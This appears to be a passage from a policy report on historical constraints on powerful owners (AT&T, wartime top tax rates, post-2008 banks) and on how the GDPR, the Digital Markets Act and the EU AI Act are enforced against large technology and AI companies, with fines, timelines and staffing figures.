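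The final challenge came from companies that wanted to sell the same services. MCI had built microwave links to carry long-distance calls cheaply, and complained that AT&T would not connect them to local lines on fair terms. The Justice Department sued again in 1974. The Defense Department objected again, but this time the antitrust division continued the case. The trial went badly for AT&T, and in January 1982 it agreed to give up its local telephone companies. They became seven independent firms on January 1, 1984, 35 years after the 1949 suit.

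AT&T lost about three-quarters of its assets in its breakup, and its share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to less than half by the late 1990s. It had no dominant owner, since some three million people held its shares. These shareholders received shares in the seven new companies, much as Rockefeller received shares in Standard Oil's successors in 1911. The companies later recombined, and in 2005 one of the seven bought what remained of AT&T and took its name.

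### Taxing the rich in the world wars

Governments have also taxed the rich heavily, whatever they owned. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, fell to 25% by 1925, then rose to 94% in 1944 and stayed above 80% until 1964. Britain's top rate reached 97.5% in the Second World War. Both countries also taxed the extra profits that companies made during the world wars.

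In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that mass conscription made these taxes politically possible. They distinguish three common arguments about fairness in the book's opening chapter, "Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?" People who argue for equal treatment want everyone to pay the same rate. Others appeal to ability to pay, because a rich person misses a given sum less than a poor one does. People who make compensatory arguments say that the state has already favoured the rich in some other way and should use taxes to make up for it.

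Conscription greatly strengthened the compensatory argument. The state was sending millions of young men to fight while people too old or too well connected to serve profited from war production. Campaigners demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labour. In Canada, for example, a Conservative prime minister's government introduced the first federal income tax in September 1917, weeks after introducing conscription.

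For their book *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage assembled two centuries of tax data from 20 countries and compared the timing of tax increases with wars, the spread of the vote and other changes, according to Michigan Radio. Countries that mobilised mass armies raised their top tax rates much more than countries that did not. A need for revenue alone does not explain the pattern, because the effect appears only in wars that involved mass mobilisation, according to the political-science site Good Authority. The book finds little evidence that democracy or rising inequality produced high taxes, according to a review in EuropeNow. This gives reason to doubt that voters will tax AI fortunes simply because the fortunes are large.

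Critics mostly accept the correlation but question the explanation. In its review *Taxing the Rich*, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours low taxes, considers the correlation well established but objects that the book offers only two pieces of evidence that ideas about fairness were the cause. The cause is also hard to isolate statistically, because most of the effect comes from two wars that the many countries in the data went through at the same time, alongside wider voting rights, stronger unions and fear of revolution. Top rates also overstate what rich people paid. America's 77% rate applied only to income above $1 million, and tax-exempt bonds let the very rich avoid it.

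In *War mobilization or war destruction?* (2019), Lukas Haffert analysed 20 developed economies and found that, among countries that had mobilised for war, those with severe damage to buildings and factories raised taxes on the rich much less than the others. He argues that the damaged countries needed private money to rebuild and were afraid of discouraging it, and he finds that West German politicians made this case after 1945. Charles Lindblom made a similar argument about investment and political power. A government that believes it urgently needs data centres may be reluctant to tax the people who can build them, even if voters think the tax is fair.

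Scheve said in Stanford News's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that the high tax rates of the post-war decades were unlikely to return because drones and professional soldiers had replaced mass armies. The book concludes, in a passage quoted in The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, that taxes on the rich will rise only if supporters of those taxes find a new way to argue that they compensate for an unfair advantage. For AI, supporters might argue that companies trained their models on other people's work without paying for it.

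### The large banks after 2008

Before the financial crisis, the six largest American banks held assets worth more than half of annual national output. The crisis made them briefly dependent on the government. In the spring of 2009, officials estimated how 19 large financial companies would cope with a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in new capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do.

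The main law, the Dodd-Frank Act, followed in July 2010. It made these stress tests permanent, created a consumer regulator and, through the "Volcker rule", banned banks from most trading for their own profit. It also left agencies nearly 400 rules to write, and after three years they had finished only about two-fifths. Banks did not have to comply fully with the main parts of the Volcker rule until July 2015.

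These rules changed what banks did, but the largest banks kept their size and influence. Their capital rose from 5.5% of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by 2015. Annual profits across American banks fell from about 12% of shareholders' investment in 2006 to about 9% in 2015, although low interest rates were partly responsible. In May 2010 the Senate voted 61–33 against a size limit that would have forced the biggest banks to shrink, and JPMorgan Chase grew from $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to about $4 trillion at the end of 2024.

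Banks then won back some of the freedom they had lost. In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $250 billion in assets from the strictest rules, after several of them lobbied for the change. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks that lobbied, collapsed five years later with about $209 billion in assets.

### What the owners lost

| Owners | What set off the challenge | Legal instrument | Time from first serious challenge to binding constraint | What they lost |
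|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Near-bankruptcy in 1772; rebellion in 1857 | Acts of 1773, 1784, 1813, 1833 and 1858 | 12 years to government control (1772–84); 86 to the end of its rule | All four, but shareholders received compensation |
| Standard Oil | Press exposure and rivals' complaints | Sherman Act suit | 21 years (1890–1911) | Freedom of conduct and central control; no lasting loss of profit |
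| Electricity holding companies | Abuses, then collapse after 1929 | Public Utility Holding Company Act | 12 years (1928–40) | Control, freedom of conduct, some political influence |
| AT&T | Rivals' complaints | Settlements of 1913, 1956 and 1982 | Under a year for the 1913 promises; 35 for the break-up (1949–84) | Control of local networks, then long-distance profit |
| The rich in the United States | World wars | Income and excess-profits taxes | 23 years from the first peacetime income tax (1894–1917) | Profit |
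| Large banks | Crash of 2008 | Stress tests and the Dodd-Frank Act | Under a year for the first capital orders; about 7 for the Volcker rule | Freedom of conduct, some profit |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Measured from the federal suit of 1906, for instance, the break-up of Standard Oil took only five years.

Standard Oil and the electricity pyramids were both broken up, but with different effects on their owners. The 1911 order separated Standard Oil's companies from one another and left the same people owning them. The 1935 Act dismantled the pyramid structure that had given a few people control, so someone who had run a $100 million utility with $200,000 could no longer do so. Breaking up an AI company on the 1911 model would probably not make its founders poorer, and if their special voting shares carried over to each new company, they would still control all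 of them.

Taxes reduced the fortunes of the rich but did not remove anyone from a company's board. Bank regulation had less effect on both wealth and control, but it changed daily business most directly by determining how much a bank could borrow and which trades it could make.

### Conditions that recur

Most of these constraints followed a crisis or scandal. AT&T's break-up is the clear exception, because the telephone system was working well in 1982. The response seems to depend on whom the crisis hurts. Parliament responded less to the deaths in Bengal than to an unpaid debt in London. A crisis can also help the people in charge, as it did in the bank rescue of 2008.

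Business rivals were important wherever the owners had a monopoly. Provincial merchants wanted access to the India trade, independent oil producers wanted fair railway rates, and MCI wanted connections to AT&T's network. They had money, lawyers and first-hand evidence, which consumers usually lack. In 2010 American shops helped to win a cap on the fees that large banks charged them for debit-card payments, even though the attempt to shrink the banks failed. But rivals had little to do with wartime taxes, and the pyramids of electricity holding companies fell mainly because investors and customers had lost money. Rivals also tend to stop campaigning once the market is open to them, and MCI, for example, had no reason to try to reduce the wealth of AT&T's shareholders.

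A regulator with staff and access to records is the condition that best fits the cases in which governments constrained powerful owners. The Board of Control read the company's letters, the Bureau of Corporations had the railway rates, and bank supervisors could examine loans that outsiders never saw. Wartime governments needed officials who could find out what large incomes were before they could tax them. The 1935 Act stayed in force for decades while the SEC's staff dwindled and most holding companies escaped its main rules, which suggests that constraints weaken when the regulator loses staff. AT&T fits the pattern less well, because the federal telephone regulator struggled to understand the company's costs, and much of the evidence against AT&T came from the Justice Department and MCI.

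Courts mattered most in the United States, where judges can strike down laws. The Supreme Court threw out a federal income tax in 1895, a year after Congress passed it, and reformers needed a constitutional amendment, ratified in 1913, to bring it back. According to the SEC, the Court had struck down nearly 200 laws regulating business by 1935 for interfering with property or contracts, so the holding companies had good reason to expect to win. The Court became much more accepting of regulation from 1937. If that change had come ten years later, the pyramids might have lasted much longer. In Britain, no court could overturn an act of Parliament. A government that doesn't have to wait for independent judges can act much faster, as Russia did against the oil company Yukos.

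### The owners nobody challenged

These cases are famous because governments confronted the owners and eventually constrained them to some degree. Suppose a country has had 100 very powerful owners, and its government seriously challenged 20 and constrained 12. The rate of constraint is 12 in 100, but a historian who studies only those 12 may conclude that democracies usually win. The historian will also find a crisis, an able regulator and friendly courts in most of the 12 cases. If the other 88 owners also lived through crises and faced able regulators, those conditions explain less than they seem to.

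Some government attempts to constrain powerful companies have failed. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that United States Steel, which then made roughly half the country's steel, was not an illegal monopoly. The government sued the computer maker IBM in 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later, on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. One official, William Baxter, made both decisions. IBM had rivals with grievances and faced the same government department as AT&T in the same years.

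Owners whom no government ever challenged are harder to find, but a study can include them by listing all the powerful owners at a given date and tracking what happened to each. Kandel and colleagues did roughly this for the United States, identifying more than 50 large pyramids in the 1930s and 1940s. By 1950, only a few small pyramids remained, along with some important ones without a controlling family, such as AT&T and the Pennsylvania Railroad. This is a high success rate for reform, and it doesn't depend on which fights people remember. But it comes from one country in one period, when a depression, a war and a president hostile to concentrated business all pushed toward reform.

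Pyramidal business groups survived in other democracies with capable governments, including Sweden and South Korea. According to Kandel and colleagues, the Wallenberg family controls companies that make up about a third of the value of Sweden's stock market in a typical year, and the Samsung group accounts for about a seventh of South Korea's economy. Sweden has also had strong unions and some of the world's highest taxes, which shows that a democracy can limit what owners earn and how they treat workers while one family keeps control for generations.

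The missing cases may also include some successes. An owner who sees a rival broken up may lower prices or drop a merger to avoid the same treatment, and historians would find no lawsuit to study. AT&T's 1913 promises, made two years after the Standard Oil judgment, are a rare example that left a written record.

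## What fines under the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act change

In most of the historical cases where pushback succeeded, officials could read the company's records. Two European Union laws, both passed before ChatGPT was released, let officials see the records of several of today's AI owners and fine a company a share of its worldwide revenue. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about people. The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties began in March 2024, applies only to the largest online platforms, among them Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

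### How a GDPR case runs

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal reason to use personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's interests. It must tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and let people see or delete it. It may send data outside the EU only if the data stays about as well protected there. For the most serious breaches, a national regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator can also order the company to stop the breach.

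Every member country has its own regulator, but a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the one where it has its European headquarters. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok, X and OpenAI, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other countries' regulators. If they object and the Irish regulator doesn't accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, settles the dispute.

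The other countries have used the board to make Ireland enforce the GDPR more strictly. In 2021 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million after the board's ruling. In 2023 Ireland did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The board required a fine, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine so far. An EU court has since confirmed that the board can also make Ireland widen an investigation, according to *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

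### Fines imposed and fines paid

European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 10, 2026, and Ireland accounted for €4.04 billion of it, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). The ten largest fines add up to about €4.6 billion, almost two-thirds of the total, and nine of the ten went to big technology companies. These are the five largest, with the time from the first complaint or the opening of the inquiry to the decision:

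| Company | Fine | Regulator | Breach | Years to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €1.2 billion | Ireland, 2023 | Sending data to the United States | 2.7 |
| Amazon | €746 million | Luxembourg, 2021 | Targeted advertising without valid consent | 3.1 |
| TikTok | €530 million | Ireland, 2025 | Sending data to China | 3.6 |
| Meta (Instagram) | €405 million | Ireland, 2022 | Exposing children's contact details | 2 |
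| TikTok | €345 million | Ireland, 2023 | Making children's accounts public by default | 2 |

By January 2026 Ireland had collected €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines, or 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Of the €1.55 billion in fines from 2023, companies had paid €815,000. Irish law bars the regulator from collecting a fine until a court confirms it, and most of the large fines are under appeal. The regulator says it doesn't consider any of the fines uncollectable, so the 0.5% reflects slow courts, not the chance that companies will eventually pay.

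The company still gains by delaying payment. If it can earn 5% a year on its money, a €100 million fine paid five years late without interest costs it only about €78 million at today's value.

A regulator's order to stop could hurt a company more than a fine, but the orders attached to the two largest Irish fines have not stopped the data transfers they targeted. In May 2023, Ireland gave Meta five months to suspend its transfers to the United States, but the European Commission approved a new legal framework for such transfers in July, before the deadline. Ireland also ordered TikTok to suspend its transfers to China unless it complied within six months, and the Irish High Court paused that order while TikTok appealed. Halpin reports in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* that in June 2026 the court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law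 but told the regulator to reconsider the order. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* describes the suspension as the part that matters commercially to TikTok.

Ireland also has a long backlog. It finished four large inquiries in 2025 and ended the year with 87 open, 53 of them cross-border. It also held 498 supervisory discussions with multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox. Some of those discussions probably led to product changes before launch, which tables of fines don't include.

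### Websites after May 2018

The best evidence on how the GDPR changed a market is several years old and concerns ordinary websites. Most sites use outside technology suppliers to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and many of those suppliers collect personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the law took effect in May 2018 to record each site's suppliers. In the first week under the law, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors.

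The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Johnson and colleagues used a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. For example, three suppliers with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market score 3,800. If customers drop the smallest and nothing else changes, the other two have 62.5% and 37.5%, and the score rises to about 5,300. In the real market, suppliers owned by Google and Facebook made most of the relative gains.

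Both effects had faded overall by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The law may still have had an effect after the return to the old level, because websites might otherwise have been using more suppliers by then.

Later studies mostly found similar effects. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert and colleagues followed about 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that sites, including those with mainly non-European audiences, cut their connections to outside suppliers, and that Google gained market share. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, covered 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of existing apps left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

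A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and consent forms over far more customers than a small one can. Customers may also trust a well-known supplier to have obeyed the law. Either would explain why a rule that applied to everyone left Google relatively stronger, at least for a while. AI developers may differ from advertising suppliers, but the cost of complying would be a bigger burden for a new developer than for Google.

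### Cases against AI products

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access four weeks later, after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

In December 2024 Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so the company paid nothing. The earlier four-week interruption of ChatGPT in Italy did lead OpenAI to change the product.

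Fines against smaller AI companies have had mixed results. In 2025 Italy fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for having no age checks. Several countries have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web, but it has no office in the EU, so the fines are difficult to collect. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group NOYB tried another approach and filed a criminal complaint against Clearview's managers, according to DLA Piper.

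Ireland's data protection regulator has mostly negotiated with the large developers. Meta planned to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in 2024, paused in June at the regulator's request, and began 11 months later with added safeguards. That delay matters in a fast-moving industry, but the company still got to use the data. An Irish inquiry into X's use of public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, was still open at the end of 2025.

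The GDPR's biggest threat to AI owners was that a court might require them to get consent from everyone whose data they used in training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would let developers rely on legitimate interest instead, with safeguards such as a right to object.

### The Google decisions of July 2026

The Digital Markets Act avoids some of the GDPR's delays. The European Commission enforces it directly, so cases don't have to go through Ireland's data protection regulator. The Act calls the platforms it covers "gatekeepers" and lists what they must and must not do. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a banned practice harmed anyone.

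On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside the Play store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The search decision covers nine Google services, from hotel and flight listings to a solitaire game (PPC Land, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

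The Commission opened both cases in March 2024 and took 28 months to decide them, against the Act's target of 12. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, mentions reports that the Commission held back for fear of President Trump's reaction, which EU officials denied. The underlying complaint dates from 2010, when the Commission first brought a case over Google's treatment of its own services. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and Google's last appeal failed in 2024.

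### Whether €890 million deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. Write G for the profit from the breach, F for the fine and p for the chance of having to pay it. The fine deters when

p × F > G.

Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about €356.5 billion in 2025. The €890 million is 0.25% of that, or what Alphabet takes in every 22 hours. The EU's antitrust penalties against Google over nearly two decades total €10.38 billion, less than 11 days of revenue at the 2025 rate.

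Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains from the particular breach. Comparing the fine with total revenue shows only that the company can afford it. The search breach lasted about 28 months, so its €460 million fine works out at €16.4 million a month. If Google had been certain from the start that it would pay the fine, favouring its own services would still have been worthwhile if doing so added more than that to monthly profit. If Google had expected a 50% chance of paying, the break-even gain would have been €8.2 million a month.

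The Act allowed a fine of up to 10% of turnover, or about €35.6 billion. That would have outweighed a gain of up to €1.27 billion a month over 28 months. The Commission chose €460 million, partly because this was one of its first decisions under the Act. It did not estimate Google's gain, because the Act requires it to consider how serious a breach is, how long it lasted and whether the company has done it before. Nobody outside Google can say whether the fine was more or less than Google earned from the breach.

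Lawsuits by rivals can raise the cost of breaking the rules. If a company also has a chance q of paying damages D, the condition becomes pF + qD > G. A court in Stockholm awarded the payments company Klarna damages over Google's treatment of rival price-comparison services. PPC Land (2026) puts Google's loss at £950 million, more than the Commission's two July fines combined. Five days after those fines, Euronews reported that Google's rivals in Europe were lining up to seek damages (*Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine*, 2026). A public finding of a breach establishes much of what claimants would otherwise have to prove, so even a small fine may lead to large damages.

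### Penalties for each further day

The July decisions also ordered Google to end both breaches within 60 days. If it did not, the Commission could fine it up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily turnover for each day of delay, or €48.8 million a day based on 2025 figures. At that maximum rate, the penalties would exceed the €460 million search fine in ten days and reach €17.8 billion in a year.

A company owes a fixed fine for past conduct whether it stops or carries on, but a daily penalty gives it a reason to stop now. Under the daily penalty, continuing the search breach would be worthwhile only if it earned Alphabet more than €48.8 million in profit a day, roughly 90 times the break-even gain under the fixed fine. A few boxes on a results page can't plausibly earn that much, especially as Alphabet makes only about 30% of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

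The timing of payment also favours the Commission. Google must pay the search fine within three months or provide a guarantee, even if it appeals, and late payment carries interest, according to PPC Land. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order either, though a court can suspend it if the company asks. However, the Commission has to take another decision to impose daily penalties, so the threat works only if Google believes the Commission would do it.

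### What changed in European search results

Google changed its search results across Europe on September 8, about two weeks before the deadline. A search for hotels, for instance, now shows one specialised search engine at the top of the page, then two more with fewer details, and below them a row of individual businesses, without features such as real-time prices. Google's algorithm still chooses the order, according to The Straits Times' *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*.

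Google described this as the largest fall in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. It said earlier changes under the Act had cut European businesses' free traffic from direct bookings by 30%, and that its tests showed users were unhappy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind the warning is Google's own. Some outside evidence supports the booking claim. The hotel-technology company Mirai found that clicks fell by 30% and direct bookings by 36% for hotels in the affected region.

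The loss of quality was partly Google's choice. The order let Google either give rivals the same prominence as its own services or remove its own services' prominence. Google did some of both, and also dropped its free product listings in Europe.

Early evidence on shopping suggests rivals gained little. The marketing-software company BrightEdge studied the new box of comparison sites in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Google Shopping appeared in it 16 to 35 times as often as the next service, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping Dominating The European Product Search Results Post DMA*. However, BrightEdge counted only appearances, and clicks and sales matter more to rivals.

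The 2017 order also started slowly. It gave Google 90 days to treat rival shopping services equally. In January 2018 those rivals had less than 1% of the shopping advertisements in Britain and about 2% in Germany. By the end of that year they had roughly a third, according to Search Engine Land's *Google PLA antitrust remedy turning comparison engines into agencies* (2018). But many of the newcomers worked more like advertising agencies than like established comparison sites, placing merchants' advertisements in Google's own box.

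Travel sites have probably done better than shopping sites. Google says Expedia and Booking.com have gained at the expense of hotels and airlines. The Commission has designated Booking.com a gatekeeper too, so part of what Google lost may have gone to another company the Act was meant to restrain.

### Opening Google to other AI companies

The search decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the parts of Google Search in which a model writes the answer. The Commission says it is still discussing with Google how the same principles should apply to them. As more people read the AI answer and skip the links, equal treatment among the links will matter less.

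Two other orders, of July 16, 2026, deal with AI directly. One requires Google to open Android, its phone software, to competing AI assistants, so that a user could activate one by voice and let it act in other apps, as Google's Gemini can. The other requires Google to share anonymised data on what people search for and click on. The recipients can include AI chatbots with a search function, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google already had to offer such data, but almost nobody took it, as European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* explains. The second order therefore specifies which data Google must share, on what conditions, and how to set the price.

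The data order takes effect in January 2027 and the Android order in July 2027. Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026) reports that Google appealed against both on September 28, arguing that they endanger users' privacy and security. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google also asked for interim relief, which could delay the orders by years. If the orders survive, they would weaken Google by strengthening competitors such as OpenAI, which is among the companies best placed to use them because so many people already use ChatGPT.

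### The four losses

Both laws have somewhat limited what owners can do, the Digital Markets Act more reliably. Google maintained for 28 months that it already complied with the Act, then redesigned its search results across Europe within seven weeks of being ordered to change. The clearest binding constraints on AI under the GDPR have been temporary. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks, and Meta had to wait 11 months.

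Fines have had little effect on profit so far. Meta's €1.2 billion fine was about 3% of its profit for 2023. Rules about fees could cost companies more than fines in the long run. Google's standard Play commission was 30%, but since June 2026 it has charged 10% on subscriptions that developers sell by sending customers outside the store. But Google made that change worldwide after the games company Epic had beaten it in an American court, so the Digital Markets Act is only partly responsible.

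No one has lost control of a company under either law, but the Digital Markets Act can lead to more than fines. If the Commission makes three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, it can open an investigation that may end with an order to sell part of the business. Google received two such decisions on the same day in July. After a forced sale, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, would still hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

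Neither law limits what owners spend on lobbying or whom they can ask for political help. According to Kirkwood, an American official told Bloomberg that the Digital Markets Act caused "90% of the problems" in trade talks with the EU. President Trump also threatened to retaliate over the fines on Google.

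## How the EU AI Act binds the companies that build the largest models

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models themselves, while the GDPR applies to AI companies because they handle personal data, and the Digital Markets Act applies to some of them because they run large platforms. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. As with the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission enforces the rules for model makers directly, in this case through its AI Office.

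The Act treats models and systems separately. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on a model that OpenAI trains. Most of the Act regulates systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as emotion recognition at work, and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding whom to hire or lend to. A shorter chapter sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products.

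### Duties and the systemic-risk threshold

Since August 2, 2025, every maker of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Each maker must also tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do. Makers of models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

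Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and protect them against theft. They must report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of such harms includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

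The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers usually estimate that number from the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days, and 100,000 chips would reach it in three. The threshold in California's law is ten times as high.

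Counting operations is useful because a company knows the count before anyone has tested the finished model. But better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its test results and number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

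A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is an exception, but the extra duties apply if the Commission disagrees. If the Commission has designated a model, its maker must wait six months before asking for a new assessment and must give new reasons.

### What the code of practice adds

The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

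Under that chapter, a company must write a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. It must also let outside evaluators test the model, unless it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. California generally allows 15 days.

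Signing the code doesn't prove that a company obeys the Act. The 2026 law that amended the Act, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes the code's legal effect as limited, though companies can rely on it to show how they comply. Meta, which didn't sign, has the same duties under the Act as the signatories and must show that it meets them in some other way. Christoph reports that the Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

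### From a conversation to a fine

From the start, the AI Office could write to companies and ask them to cooperate, but it could not compel them until August 2, 2026. Its powers escalate roughly as follows.

| Step | What the AI Office needs | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | The company's cooperation | Decline, and risk a formal request |
| Information request | A legal basis, a stated purpose and a deadline | Ask for more time before the deadline |
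| Access to the model | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | Object that an outside evaluator is not independent or qualified |
| Required measures | Grounds to require compliance or, for risk reduction, serious concern after an evaluation | Offer its own commitments instead |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A case that the step is necessary and appropriate | Offer commitments, or ask a court to suspend the order |
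| Fine | A deliberate or negligent breach, and preliminary findings | Answer the findings in writing, then appeal |

A company usually has two months to ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use formal powers where these are not enough. The dialogues let companies correct problems without a public fight, but outsiders can't tell what the AI Office asked for or accepted.

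If the Commission evaluates a model itself, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows it to request the model's source code and weights (the trained parameters), access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. When it hires outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous 12 months.

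Under the same rules, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, even before it opens proceedings, if it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. For a company that depends on a new release, this could be worse than a fine years later.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions, but its employees can't. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. On appeal, the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

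The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for refusing investigators access to a model or sending them misleading answers, even if it has done nothing else wrong. For Alphabet, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about €10.7 billion. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would come to about $40 billion over a full year, and 3% of that is $1.2 billion. That is 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation, but only about ten days of OpenAI's operating losses in the same quarter. Like Google's fines under the Digital Markets Act, such a fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains from the breach.

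### The people who have to do it

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. These figures come from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, cited in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission then announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

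Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The SEC had more than 200 people working on America's electricity holding companies in the 1940s. The AI Office competes with AI companies for the same small group of specialists, and the companies can pay much more.

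The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to have adequate resources but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen promised to expand the EU's capacity for testing AI models by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then, the AI Office will depend heavily on outside experts and the companies' own tests.

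### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. On September 1, 2026, it confirmed that it had sent information requests to more than thirty AI companies, which it didn't name (Boursorama, 2026). Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some developers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission.

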